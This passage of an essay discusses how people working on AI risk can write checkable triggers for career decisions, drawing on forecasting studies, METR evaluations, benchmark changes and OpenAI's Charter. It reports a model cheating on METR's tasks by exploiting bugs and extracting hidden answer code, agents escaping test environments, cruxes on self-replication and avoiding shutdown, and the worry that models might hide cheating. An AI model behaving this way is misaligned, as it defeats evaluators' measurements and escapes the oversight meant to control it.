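A second measure, *value of discrimination*, is how much two people should expect an answer to shrink their disagreement. A negative value means they should expect to disagree more. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when running "in the wild". In its ten-minute or one-hour version, this was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the forecasts of the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

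| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI combined the two chances in the first row into a single chance of about 22% and reported that the crux should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives 21.7. The published figure seems to come from applying the 5.35% reduction on FRI's logarithmic scale to the 22.7 points. On either calculation, the best shared crux that 22 people could find in eight weeks should narrow the gap by about one point.

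Even that point depends on whose forecast of the evaluators' findings is right. Blake's credence barely moves, so nearly all the change in the gap comes from Yael's, which she should expect to stay the same on average. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if the chance that evaluators will find these abilities is 31.5%, as Yael estimates, but should shrink by 1.8 points if it is 15%, as Blake estimates. The predicted agreement therefore depends on Yael having overestimated that chance.

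The medians also show little sign of the two groups converging. The median sceptic would raise their forecast tenfold, to 1%, if the evaluators reached this conclusion, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening. The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would make them more or less worried. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. One would have been a little less worried, because it would show that evaluators were good enough to discover such abilities by 2030. The group as a whole would learn more from several years in which nobody found such abilities.

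### Why the two groups needed different evidence

The concerned group's best crux for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. War between major powers came next, and would raise the median forecast to 40%. The evaluators' finding and a theoretical solution to alignment also scored well. The sceptics' best crux was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. Progress in lethal technologies came next, followed by an AI system deliberately swinging an election and developers having to shut down an expensive system that had sought power.

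These lists follow from what each group doubted. Many sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody by 2100, and saw little reason to expect AI systems to seek power by default. They wanted to see a weapon that could kill everybody, or a system that had tried to take control. The concerned group gave more weight to long theoretical arguments, so a theoretical solution would matter more to them. Both groups gave a 5% chance that experts chosen by the concerned team would agree on such a solution by 2030. If the experts did agree, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2% and the sceptics' median would not change.

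Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants expected their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, though they could not rule out social pressure. The four people Shlegeris named would provide the same kind of evidence, and two of them, Christiano and Soares, were also among FRI's five. Using respected colleagues' views as a trigger works only if those colleagues base their views on something other than each other's opinions.

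The views of alignment researchers are also the evidence least likely to settle an argument. The question about them drove the two groups further apart than any other. The median sceptic would ignore the answer, and one said that if these researchers hadn't already convinced him, he wasn't sure why a change in their views should.

### Growth and milestones

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half of each group thought this had little to do with AI risk. Many also pointed out that 4% growth would not be very surprising by past standards, so it would be weak evidence even that AI had transformed the economy.

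Faster growth would be harder to dismiss, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. If world output grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would not change it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI capable of producing it would be dangerous. For the concerned group, this was the most informative question in the study, with a median score of 8.9%, but the same news might lead half the group to start work and the other half to stop. Anyone who wants to use growth as a trigger should decide beforehand whether it would raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

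Many milestones in AI ability also scored poorly, probably because the groups mostly agreed about how the technology would develop. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. News that AI had reached an earlier milestone would mostly confirm what both expected. The median forecasts for the question on AI coding were 70% and 65%, and a yes would not have changed the median forecasts of catastrophe.

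A question can also score low because it tests an important idea poorly. Both groups cared about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it had no value at the median in either group. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. The sceptics had asked for real-world evidence, which four papers would not necessarily provide.

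### Questions from interviews

FRI had also been trying to get better questions from experts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly shift their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Some of these events depended on earlier ones, hence the name "trees". They turned the answers into 75 questions.

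Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. The authors compared 13 of them with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 beat all ten popular questions. These are the top five from each source, with the average share of the maximum value of information:

| From the interviews | Score | From the platforms | Score |
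|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms or access | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that seeks power | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
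| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not significant. The popular questions provided very little information, which makes large ratios easier to reach. People on forecasting platforms generally choose questions because they find them interesting, not because the answers would be evidence about something else. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions but only 7% on the platforms.

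The second question in the left column defines such an event precisely. The event would count if, by 2030, AI systems froze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or kept at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Similar tests covered movement, internet access, housing and jobs. Judging by the third question, economic evidence can be useful after all, perhaps because revenue from deep learning is more directly tied to AI than a country's growth rate is.

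The scores come from only eight people, all relatively sceptical, who made very quick forecasts about remote events. One person with an unusual view could raise an average considerably. The experts tended to learn more from questions about alignment and advanced abilities, so this ranking would be a poor list of triggers for someone already in AI safety. The method is easier to reuse. It involves asking a person for a plausible event that would change their mind, and continuing to ask until the event is concrete enough for someone else to recognise.

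### Changing a belief without changing a decision

A question can score well on FRI's measure without changing what anyone does. Suppose the researcher and engineer from the earlier example both give catastrophe a 25% chance and use that figure as their credence that the problem is pressing. She will leave safety work if her credence falls below 24%, and he will enter it if his rises above 36%. Learning the answer to FRI's example crux would move them both to either 6.2% or 29.7%.

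At 6.2%, the researcher leaves and gains about 1.8 units of good a year. There is a 20% chance of this, so the answer is worth about 0.36 units a year to her. The engineer has the same credence and the same crux, with the same score, but he stays where he is whatever he learns, so the answer is worth nothing to him.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also gives a more extreme example, a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if an event happened or 0.41% if it didn't. This crux has nearly twice the share of maximum value that the concerned participant's has, but it would not bring the sceptic near a threshold of 36%. It might not affect people with much lower thresholds either, since several of the sceptics already considered 1% alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one said. Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60%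 of humanity was 1% or 25%. For that person, most of the disagreement FRI was studying had no bearing on what governments should do.

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. But the two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. Someone who accepts the sceptics' dates can agree that the danger is serious and still leave the work to later generations. So the date is a crux for their career, as is whether their own work would reduce the risk. FRI's forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 only partly capture the date, and they don't measure whether a person's work would help.

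FRI rightly gives unlikely events lower scores, because someone deciding what to investigate shouldn't spend a year on a question whose answer will almost certainly be no. But keeping a rare event on a list of triggers takes very little effort. FRI calls such events "red flags" if they would greatly raise a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe and "green flags" if they would greatly lower it. One red flag for sceptics was a pair of incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this a chance of about 0.2%, so it scored close to zero, but it would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. Such an event is worth listing if the new estimate would be high enough to change the person's work.

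### What has happened since

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's cruxes do not resolve until 2030. Some cannot resolve sooner, because they depend on what superforecasters will think in 2030 or on average growth up to that year. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* treats the 2030 questions from an earlier tournament as unresolved. It also leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

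Early results give little reason to prefer either camp. The earlier tournament, held in 2022, had 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On those questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

The question about evaluators could resolve early if they concluded that leading models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, which looks like the sort of real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for. But an escape is not enough to settle the question, because an agent might escape from a test without being able to do all three.

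People may also disagree about how capable a model must be to count. One sceptic in the study objected that the answer to whether a model has the three abilities might be "Yes, but only barely". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one criterion was much harder than the others for a leading model that runs on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. Someone who made this crux a trigger in 2023 could now disagree in good faith with a colleague about whether it had fired.

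## Writing a trigger that can be checked

Better wording can settle many disputes like the one over FRI's best shared crux before anyone has a stake in the answer, though it can't prevent every one.

### States and dates

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who now writes about decisions, advises people to draw up *kill criteria*, a list of signals that it is time to quit. Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives a common form: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit."

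In one of Duke's examples, a poker player must leave the table after losing $2,000, which anyone can check by counting the chips. Some of the criteria in Wharton School's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals*, which is based on Duke's book *Quit*, are harder to check. A player might resolve to keep going unless much better players join, or unless they are feeling emotional, but someone who is losing money is badly placed to judge either. A salesperson who will pursue a lead "unless I can't get an executive in the room" has set no deadline, so they can always hope for a meeting next month. Duke also suggests asking a mentor to act as a "quitting coach" who holds the person to the criteria, which is easier with a $2,000 limit than with a rule about emotions.

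These examples mostly concern things the person can observe directly. A trigger about AI usually depends on something that another organisation measures, using methods it may change. The trigger therefore needs *resolution criteria*, a written rule for deciding whether it has fired. Besides the state and the date, the person has to choose a source of data, a version of the test and a judge for unclear cases. They also have to decide what happens if the source disappears, and whether they will act when the trigger fires or only review the decision.

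### One model, three results

In June 2026 METR, the organisation in FRI's crux, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can run by itself.

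Suppose someone had resolved to change jobs when a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, a working week. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

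| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Does not fire |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Fires |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Someone with a 40-hour trigger could defend whichever row suited them. The right row depends on what the trigger is for. A person who wants to know when AI can do a week of honest work should count cheating as failure. A person worried about AI systems evading restrictions may care more that the model could find the hidden code. METR's usual rule is a sensible default, because METR chose it before anyone knew how this model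 would score.

The trigger also has to specify whether it uses the central estimate or the lower end of the interval. If it used the lower end, it would not fire on either of the first two rows. Either way, 40 hours was a poor threshold for this test. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so a 40-hour horizon is an extrapolation.

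Even a reliable 40-hour figure would not mean people could hand over every shorter task. The model would still fail half the tasks of about that length, and some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. METR's tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and can be marked by a computer, which is not true of most jobs. When researchers applied the same method to other fields in 2025, they found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. At that ratio, a model with a 40-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes for operating a computer by sight.

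The measurements show a trend over many models more reliably than they rank two recent ones, because the error on a single model has usually been a factor of two or more in each direction. A cautious person could require two models from different companies to pass the threshold before the trigger fires.

The source of the data may not be fully independent either. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that this approval process did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Anyone waiting for a finding from METR should decide beforehand what they will do if no report appears. Reviewing their own work at that point is safer than assuming that METR found nothing.

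It can even be unclear whether a result should make a researcher more or less worried. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A researcher who plans to stop worrying when measured cheating rates fall needs a way to tell whether models are cheating less or hiding it better.

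### When the test changes

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's scores with two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material available to it at each step. A trigger set at 90% would have fired only with the second harness. The standard harness is the natural choice for comparing models, but someone who wants to know what a company can get out of its own model might reasonably choose the one with OpenAI's features.

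A benchmark can also stop being useful before a trigger's date. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and argued for retiring it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that many of the problems it audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A high score might therefore come partly from memory.

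In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems and had 43 problems in the hardest tier instead of 50. The best score on the original tier had been about 5% in July 2025. According to QbitAI, a technology news site, Astra had scored 97.6% on the new tier by September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Someone who had resolved in 2025 to rethink their career if a model passed 50% by 2030 would have had to decide whether the new version counted, and would have had far less time to prepare than they expected.

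The simplest way to protect a trigger from changes to a test is to name the test's version and a rule for replacing it, such as using whichever successor the same organisation recommends. If there is no successor, the trigger can lapse and prompt a review. The person should not treat a retired test as one that AI failed, because organisations often retire tests when models do too well on them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

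Companies can write triggers too. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI says it fears that late-stage AGI development will become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

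OpenAI's promise has an observation, a threshold and an action, which is more than most public promises have. But OpenAI names nobody to judge the probability. If its own leaders do it, they have the same temptation as Shlegeris did with his 30%, and much more money at stake. They would also have to decide whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, which the Charter doesn't define. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival has passed the threshold, but it may not build AGI before OpenAI does. The threshold itself is tentative, since the Charter gives it only as what a typical condition "might be". An outsider who thinks the condition has been met has no agreed way to show it.

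The vagueness is defensible because nobody knew in 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter, what a project close to AGI would look like, and a precise test from that year would probably be useless now. But OpenAI could still have decided who would judge whether the condition had been met. It could, for instance, ask an outside panel of forecasters for the probability once a year and publish its estimate.

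A separate contract can also prevent the action a trigger calls for. According to a report that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put keeping this clause first on a list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Amodei then discovered that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Merging with a rival would have been one obvious way for OpenAI to assist it, and Microsoft could have blocked the merger even though the Charter's wording hadn't changed.

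The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter and report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. But according to Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, the clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

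Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*, which set out five principles for OpenAI in April 2026. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is compatible with the promise but much weaker, since a company can collaborate with a rival and still compete with it. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to use its first annual report to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

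OpenAI also had a model reach a threshold before it had finished writing the action. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, sets a "critical" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI had intended to specify the safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but Not For Private Gain says that it rated Astra critical for cyber capabilities before doing so and had to improvise. An individual who writes "I will do something else" as the action can expect the same trouble.

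### What a bet adds

A bet gives someone else a reason to look for loopholes in the wording before the event. It also forces both people to say how likely they think the event is, which many triggers leave out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the people on Shlegeris's list, disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. In 2022 they recorded forecasts on whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won.

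If Yudkowsky's forecast was exactly 16% and Christiano's exactly 8%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had given the two views equal odds should then have given Yudkowsky's 67%. If no system had reached gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. So even a bet between two well-informed people produced less evidence than the researcher in the earlier example would need to change jobs.

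The wording mattered here too. The IMO Grand Challenge, an existing contest for the same feat, required the system to be open source before the olympiad began. Neither company's system was, so a bet under the Grand Challenge's rules would have had the opposite result.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, offered a bet in 2022 to people who expected AGI soon. He listed milestones, including high scores on particular tests and an olympiad gold medal, and bet that few of them would happen by 2026. He conceded in March 2023, before he had lost, because he thought he very probably would lose and that any win would probably be on a technicality.

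Barnett's concession suggests that a trigger could usefully include permission to act early once it is nearly certain to fire. This permission should apply only when the person would rather not act. Barnett was giving up money, so his judgment was easy to trust. A researcher who badly wants to leave the field and decides that her stop trigger is "nearly certain" to fire should wait for the date.

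Bets are a limited substitute for triggers. A stake of a few hundred dollars won't make anyone change careers, and a bet does not specify what the loser will do about their work. People who disagree about catastrophe may still agree about what will happen in the next few years, as FRI's participants often did, and then they have little to bet on.

### Rewriting a vague trigger

Suppose an engineer who writes code for an alignment team's experiments resolves that "if AI gets really capable I will switch". She first has to ask which capability would change the value of her work. She thinks that if AI systems could do most of her projects, she would be more useful checking the research they produce. A full version of her resolution, with invented details, might read as follows.

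| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Observation | A model that my team can use completes coding projects from our private archive. Each took one of us about a week. |
| Threshold | It completes at least 12 projects out of 20, then at least 12 out of another 20. |
| Version | I locked the projects, the instructions, the harness and a budget of $500 per project in a file on 1 December 2026. |
| Counting rule | An attempt that breaks the instructions is a failure. |
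| Judge | Priya, from another team, marks the work. We mix in projects by people and don't tell her which are which. |
| Dates | We test in June and December 2027, with new projects each time. The trigger expires on 31 December 2027. |
| If the test breaks | If Priya is unavailable, Tom judges. If the projects leak or we have no suitable model, I review the decision within a month. |
| If the result is unclear | If a different counting rule would change the answer, I review the decision within two weeks. |
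| Action | If the trigger fires, I take no new coding projects. Within three months I work full time on checking AI research. |

The second set of 20 projects makes it less likely that a model passes by luck. A model that can do only half of such projects would complete 12 or more out of 20 about 25% of the time, but it would pass both sets only about 6% of the time. A model that can do 70% of them would pass both about 79% of the time. These figures assume the projects are independent, which isn't quite true if the archive has many similar ones.

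She locks the instructions as well as the projects because METR believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The private archive makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers, and no outside organisation can retire the test. The disadvantage is that the result will apply mainly to her own team's projects, not to AI in general. That is enough for this decision, but the test would be a poor way to judge whether AI was likely to cause a catastrophe.

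Under the last two conditions, she reviews the question again if the result is unclear and must move if it is clear. She should get her manager's agreement to the move now, because otherwise she can only request it. She also has to find out whether Priya is willing to mark 20 projects, and 40 if the model passes the first set. If that is too much work, a smaller test may be better despite making more errors, because nobody would run the more careful one.

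### What to publish

The engineer could publish everything in the table except the projects and the two names. Other people could then point out flaws in the method or run it on their own archives. Publication would also let colleagues compare thresholds. If one engineer would switch at 12 projects out of 20 and another only at 19, that disagreement is worth discussing before either has results.

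The projects should stay private, because a company could train a model on them, even by accident. The same applies to confidential information from an employer and to facts about savings, health or family that affect when the person can move. Someone whose trigger is for leaving an employer may have to keep more of it private. To show later that she has not altered the hidden parts, the engineer can publish a *cryptographic hash* of the file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone changed it.

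Publishing a trigger makes it harder to ignore, because other people can ask what happened. It also makes a mistaken trigger harder to abandon, because an honest correction can look like an excuse. Altman promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change, and an individual can do the same by leaving the old wording up beside the new and explaining the change. Readers can then see that the trigger was rewritten, although the change may still not be justified.

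Someone who expects to learn a lot in the next year may do better to share the trigger only with a quitting coach. The coach can ask whether the trigger has fired, and the person can admit a mistake without having to defend it in public. Others can't learn from the trigger in the meantime, but they can read it after it has fired or expired.

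## Waiting for a signal before starting work on AI risk

A signal for starting work on AI risk can be precisely defined and still come too late. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that this usually happens to people who wait for a clear sign, because none will come in time.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky's argument starts with real fire alarms. Most of them ring when there is no fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke will walk out when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky argues that this is because an alarm creates *common knowledge*: everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Once the alarm has rung, nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks people who sit and watch smoke are mostly afraid of looking foolish, and mistake this fear for doubt about the fire.

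He then argues that nothing in AI will do the same job before AGI exists. Inventions have seemed remote even to their inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. People outside the leading project know less than Wright and Fermi did. Researchers inside it will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them for work that has become easy, so they can't judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels.

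Individual achievements don't settle the question either, since people can explain each one away. Before a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, some people thought winning would require progress towards general intelligence. Afterwards, the main lesson was that chess didn't require it. Yudkowsky agreed with that lesson and found a computer's later victory at Go more worrying, but he admitted that anyone could argue the opposite.

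One reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. After each failure, the expected wait is still 20 rolls, even if the next roll will be the 1. If AI progressed like that, a sensible forecaster could give no warning. But METR's time horizons have followed a fairly steady trend, so people can probably learn more before AGI arrives than the comparison implies.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people who put something off tend to keep putting it off. In MIRI's early years, people who planned to donate the following year often had the same plan a year later. He expects the same of people who plan to start work on alignment once AI is better understood. If a sign did convince everyone, many people would start at the same time, so each newcomer would add less.

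He suggests that anyone who feels too uncertain to act imagine that everyone shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed that it was time to start. If starting now then feels much easier, uncertainty about the date wasn't what was holding them back. He also suggests that anyone who plans to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months coming up with the best plan they can, and publish it even if it's bad.

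Yudkowsky mainly criticizes people who wait for an event they haven't specified. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which aliens are due to land in thirty years. Yudkowsky says that anyone who seriously meant to prepare later would have a schedule showing what to start and when. His argument doesn't rule out a start trigger with a date and an action, since that would be an entry in the schedule. But it does count against choosing an observation as the trigger on the grounds that everyone will find it convincing.

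### The smoke-filled room

The evidence about embarrassment comes mainly from one experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) asked people to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Some participants were alone and others sat in groups of three. A Macmillan textbook describes another version, in which a participant sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires.

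According to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75% of the people who were alone had reported the smoke within four minutes, compared with 12% of the groups of three. Only three of the eight groups ever reported it, although smoke eventually filled the room. Yudkowsky says that 10% of the participants who sat with actors responded.

If each person in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups. The actual figure was 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that big.

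The groups were also slower to notice the smoke, with the first person in a group taking over twenty seconds and people on their own about five. The two psychologists thought that people avoid looking around in company because staring is rude, and that they find it "embarrassing to look overly concerned", as Time quoted them. Each person looks calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone concludes from the calm faces that nothing is wrong.

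Later studies mostly found the same effect. According to CNM, a 2011 analysis that pooled more than 100 studies with over 7,500 participants found that people helped more when fewer others were present. But the difference was smaller when the need for help was obvious. If the same is true of AI, embarrassment should hold people back less as the danger becomes clearer, even if no single event serves as an alarm.

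### Do alarms work that way?

Katja Grace, who came up with the example of the boat and the waterfall, doubts that fire alarms do what Yudkowsky thinks. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings. The person alone gets up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stay where they are. The professor in the film told her that the experiment was genuine but that his team never wrote it up. In another film, people hear an alarm and wait for somebody to tell them what to do, then move quickly once a fire warden arrives and tells them to leave.

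She also discusses a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She isn't sure that reluctance to leave explains the deaths. All this is anecdotal, but it is a problem for the theory, because people who know that others sometimes ignore alarms can't be sure they won't look silly for leaving when one sounds.

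Grace suggests several less dramatic ways in which fire alarms could work. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise. Students in a university dormitory leave because they would get in trouble with the university if they stayed. An alarm also gives a nervous person a reason to leave that they can cite to others, besides thinking they smell smoke. Each of these can help a little, or help only some people, and none requires everyone to change their mind at once.

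She is also unsure what the smoke experiment shows. Perhaps the groups were right to stay calm, since three doubtful impressions are better evidence than one, and there was no fire. Participants who stayed didn't report feeling embarrassed. They said they had decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam, and two thought it was a gas to make them answer truthfully.

In another experiment by the same psychologists, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% tried to help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening, according to Macmillan. This result is harder to explain by embarrassment, because the participants couldn't see one another and so had little reason to worry about how they looked.

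Grace thinks people may dislike standing out for any reason, not just fear. She expects she would find it about as hard to leave a roomful of people because banknotes were falling past the window as because she was afraid. She still guesses that people feel somewhat more pressure to hide fear than to show it.

She also objects more broadly that people deal with most dangers without an alarm. Scientists raised concerns about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering while the evidence was still disputed. A few people worried first and investigated, and others gradually joined them. She therefore rejects Yudkowsky's choice between acting now and waiting forever. She thinks people can decide how much evidence they need, and should require somewhat less to allow for social pressure. Somebody who thought it best to do nothing about AI shouldn't start work merely because they learn that no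 alarm will ring.

She suggests many ways to make it easier to act. Somebody can go first and accept the embarrassment. People can discuss a worry in pairs before raising it in a large meeting. They can cite evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgment, such as her survey in which the median machine learning expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Institutions can write cautious rules well before an emergency, when caution doesn't look like panic. She also recommends personal triggers, "so that you at least notice if your standards are slipping". If alarms matter, people can build them by agreeing beforehand on measurements of AI and on what to do when a measurement passes some level.

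Grace has the better account of alarms, but she concedes that the gradual process she describes isn't obviously adequate for AI. Whether it works depends on how long people take to become convinced and then to become useful.

### Lead time

Suppose an engineer needs three years of training before he can do useful safety work, and the sign he is waiting for will come two years before the last date on which that work could help. If he starts training only when he sees the sign, he will finish a year too late, even if the sign is never wrong.

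He needs a sign that comes at least three years before the deadline, and preferably earlier, so he has time to do some work. But earlier signs are usually less reliable. The following invented figures show how much reliability he should be willing to give up.

The engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become a catastrophic danger, with a deadline at least five years away. By training, he gives up 9 units of good, equal to three years in his present job at 3 units a year. If the danger is real, he would do 30 more units of good a year in safety work than in his present job during the last two years before the deadline. Otherwise, the two jobs are equally valuable.

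| Policy | Warning before the deadline | Chance of the sign if the danger is real | Chance of the sign if it isn't | Starts that are false alarms | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an early sign | 5 years | 80% | 30% | 60% | 6.0 units |
| Wait for a better sign | 4 years | 80% | 10% | 33% | 2.6 units |
| Wait for a perfect sign | 2 years | 100% | 0% | 0% | −1.8 units |
| Start now | At least 5 years | No sign | No sign | 80% | 3.0 units |

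If he starts training whenever he sees the early sign, he does so correctly 16% of the time (80% of 20%) and wrongly 24% of the time (30% of 80%). He gives up 9 units in both cases and gains 60 only in the first, so his average gain is 0.16 × 60 − 0.40 × 9, or 6 units.

So his best trigger is wrong more than half the time. Starting now is worth slightly more than waiting for the better sign, which supports Yudkowsky, but waiting for the early sign is worth twice as much as starting now. A start trigger can therefore still make sense if he can find a sign this informative this early. That is hard in AI because nobody knows the deadline, so nobody can be sure how much warning a sign gives.

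As in the earlier example, his threshold rises as time runs out. With five years left, training is worthwhile if his credence is above 15%, because 15% of 60 is 9. With four years left, he can work for only one useful year, so the threshold is 30%. With three years left or fewer, no evidence would justify training. Someone who asks for more proof as the deadline gets closer may be calculating correctly, but they are in that position because they waited.

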